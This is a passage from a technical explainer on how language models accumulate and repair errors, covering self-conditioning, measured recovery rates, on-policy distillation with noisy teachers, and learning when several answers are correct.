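Models that reason before answering may avoid the problem. In the running-sum task, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one, and their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. But *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong answers in a conversation lowered the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, and Gemini was allowed to think first. In that study, the wrong answers were to the same question the model had to answer, which makes them harder to ignore than an old total. Training on conversations with deliberately inserted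 mistakes made smaller models considerably more robust.

Self-conditioning affects what happens after the first error, and hence the chance of repairing it. It doesn't change LeCun's formula, which gives the probability that a text contains no errors and so depends only on error rates when the preceding text is correct.

### Can a model repair its errors?

Suppose a text goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token, and a text that has gone wrong returns to a correct course with some fixed probability at each later token. The chance that it is on course at the end is then:

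| Chance of repair per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 1% | 94% | 91% | 91% |

Any fixed chance of repair replaces the decay to zero with a stable level. A participant in the forum debate *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* made the underlying point that a model that writes out its reasoning can state a wrong answer, notice the mistake and revise it. (The final answer has to be correct, but the text before it doesn't.)

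*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning to measure how often the models recovered. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 43% of cases on a set of school mathematics problems and 82% on a harder set. Models of the R1 family rarely corrected the error in writing, but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases on the school problems.

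A language model's mistakes can become harder to repair as it continues writing. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took Qwen3-4B's failed solutions to competition problems, cut each one off at ten different points and let the model finish each fragment 16 times. In the solutions shown, the model often succeeded from the early fragments, but beyond some point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

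Some errors persist until something outside the model corrects them. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records with thinking turned off. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one number in the model's history by ten, it continued counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. In another 20 runs, Serval added a reminder of the true count before each message, and the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

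Recovering from errors is harder for agents that act on the world, since they can't cancel a payment by deleting a sentence. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 errors that agents had made in customer service, personal apps and similar simulated tasks, then let 12 models take over immediately afterwards. The best model completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% with instructions for the repair. A recovery counted only if the agent fixed the error, finished the task and, in the customer-service tasks, told the user about the error. At least 15 of the errors were impossible to undo.

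So (1 − e)ⁿ describes some tasks well and others badly, depending mostly on whether errors can be undone. It doesn't set a general limit on how long a text a model can get right. In Sinha and colleagues' 2025 test, GPT-5 with reasoning added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn and was right at least 80% of the time. Even if every error were final, this would require an error rate no higher than about one in 10,000 per step. The next best model managed 432 steps, and none of the models tested got beyond six without written reasoning.

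### On-policy distillation

If models do badly after their own errors because human text rarely shows how to recover from them, interactive imitation should help. Its usual form for language models is on-policy distillation. A student model generates an answer, and a teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the process repeats with new answers. As in DAgger, the learner's actions determine which states it is trained on, but the teacher provides a full probability distribution for each state rather than a single action.

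Training can use the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions in either direction. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.495 each and a third, bad token 0.01. One student spreads its probability evenly over all three, and another puts 0.98 on the first and 0.01 on each of the others. The forward KL divergence averages over the teacher's choices and is lower for the even student (0.36 against 1.59), because the concentrated student rarely writes the second token, which the teacher writes almost half the time. The reverse KL divergence averages over the student's choices and is lower for the concentrated student (0.63 against 0.91), because it rarely writes the bad token.

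On-policy distillation often beats cloning in practice, even when student and teacher have the same architecture. This is puzzling, because Foster and colleagues had shown that if the student can represent the teacher, no method does much better than cloning in the worst case. Sriraman and colleagues explain it by supposing that the teacher is noisy. At each step the teacher follows a clean expert with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The student observes only the mixture but has to match the clean expert.

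In a demonstration, a noisy action also changes every later state. With η = 0.2 and 31 steps, only about one demonstration in 1,000 contains no noise, and in the worst case the others reveal nothing about how the expert would have finished. When the student writes, a noisy answer from the teacher spoils one piece of advice and leaves the text as it was. The results below use ε for the permitted squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories of the student and the clean expert, and omit constants:

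| What the student learns from | Assumptions | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy demonstrations | Noise known, clean expert deterministic | log\|Π\| / (ε · (1 − η)^(H+2)) |
| Noisy advice on its own episodes | Noise known | H² · log\|Π\| / (ε² · (1 − η)²) |
| Noisy advice on its own episodes | Noise unknown, clean expert deterministic, α(1 + ρ) < 1 | log\|Π\| / (ε · (1 − α(1 + ρ))²) |

With η = 0.2, noise multiplies the number of demonstrations in the first row by about 1,600 for 31 steps and 1.6 million for 62 steps. Sriraman and colleagues proved that no method based on demonstrations alone can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

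In the last row, α is an upper limit on η, and no action receives more than a share ρ of the noise. The right action then has a probability of at least 1 − α and any wrong action at most αρ, so the condition ensures that the right action is always the teacher's most likely one. If the noise is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, this holds even when most of the teacher's actions are noise. If all the noise can fall on one wrong token, fewer than half of the teacher's actions can be noise. Without an assumption like this, the student can't separate the expert's habits from the noise.

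The experiments support a variant of on-policy distillation more than the standard form. In the variant, the student always writes its most likely token instead of sampling one. One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. The teacher made an error with probability 0.2 at each token, and after any error in the text its advice was pure noise, a harsher condition than the theorem assumes. The variant reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard distillation learned nothing in over a million interactions. When the teacher made no errors, cloning learned fastest.

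In the experiments on school mathematics problems, the teacher had a billion parameters and the student 270 million, so the student probably couldn't represent the teacher. With ordinary sampling, the teacher solved 60% of the problems, and every interactive method clearly beat cloning. Making the sampling much more random reduced the teacher's score to zero, and only the variant with the reverse divergence still learned anything useful.

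Errors in a student's text may also mislead the teacher. One remedy, self-distillation, uses the same model as teacher and student but shows the teacher the solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) had such teachers continue texts that already contained an error. The teachers reached the right answer 60 to 71 percentage points more often when given the correct solution than when given the solution to a different problem. Giving them the solution to a different problem was no better than giving them none.

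### When several answers are acceptable

Cloning tries to reproduce how often the expert gives each answer, but a user with a mathematics question needs only one correct solution. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, treat a whole answer as a single action. They assume that the rule that determines which answers are correct belongs to a known set of candidates, and make no assumption about how the expert chooses among correct answers.

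Maximum likelihood can fail here with any amount of data. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. Rule A, which is the correct rule, accepts answers 1 to 11, and rule B accepts answer 1 and answers 12 to 20. The expert always gives answer 1. The learner considers two policies, one for each rule, and each policy chooses uniformly at random among the answers its rule accepts. Answer 1 has probability 1/11 under the policy for A and 1/10 under the policy for B, so maximum likelihood selects the policy for B, which is wrong nine times out of ten.

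A table could copy answer 1, but it would be useless for new questions. The same problem arises if the learner can choose any policy whose answers are all accepted by a single rule. Suppose one rule accepts only "0" as the answer to any question and another accepts both "0" and "1". If the first rule is the true one, every demonstrated answer is "0", which both rules accept. A learner that answers "0" to every question it has seen and "1" to every other question therefore still maximises the likelihood.

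Both failures disappear if the learner prefers answers that many of the remaining rules accept. One way to do this gives every rule a weight of 1 and then, for each question:

1. The learner gives the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight.
2. It sees the expert's answer and discards all rules that reject it.
3. It doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

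If the expert is always right, the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of rules, even though it is never told whether its answers are correct. Step 2 discards the rules that accept only the learner's answer, and step 3 doubles the weight of those that accept only the expert's. The discarded rules weigh at least as much as the others did before doubling, so the total weight never rises above its original value of |R|. The true rule is never discarded, and its weight doubles with every mistake but can't exceed that total. With 1,000 rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many answers are possible.

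Joshi and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for their own method. For m independent questions and an expert who is always right, the expected share of wrong answers is at most of order log|R|/m, and the guarantee weakens gradually if the expert is sometimes wrong. If a neural network with N parameters of 32 bits each computes the rules, log₂|R| is at most 32N, and collecting that many examples is practical only for small networks. The three steps above require a separate weight for each of the 2³²ᴺ rules, which would be impossible to store even for a small network.
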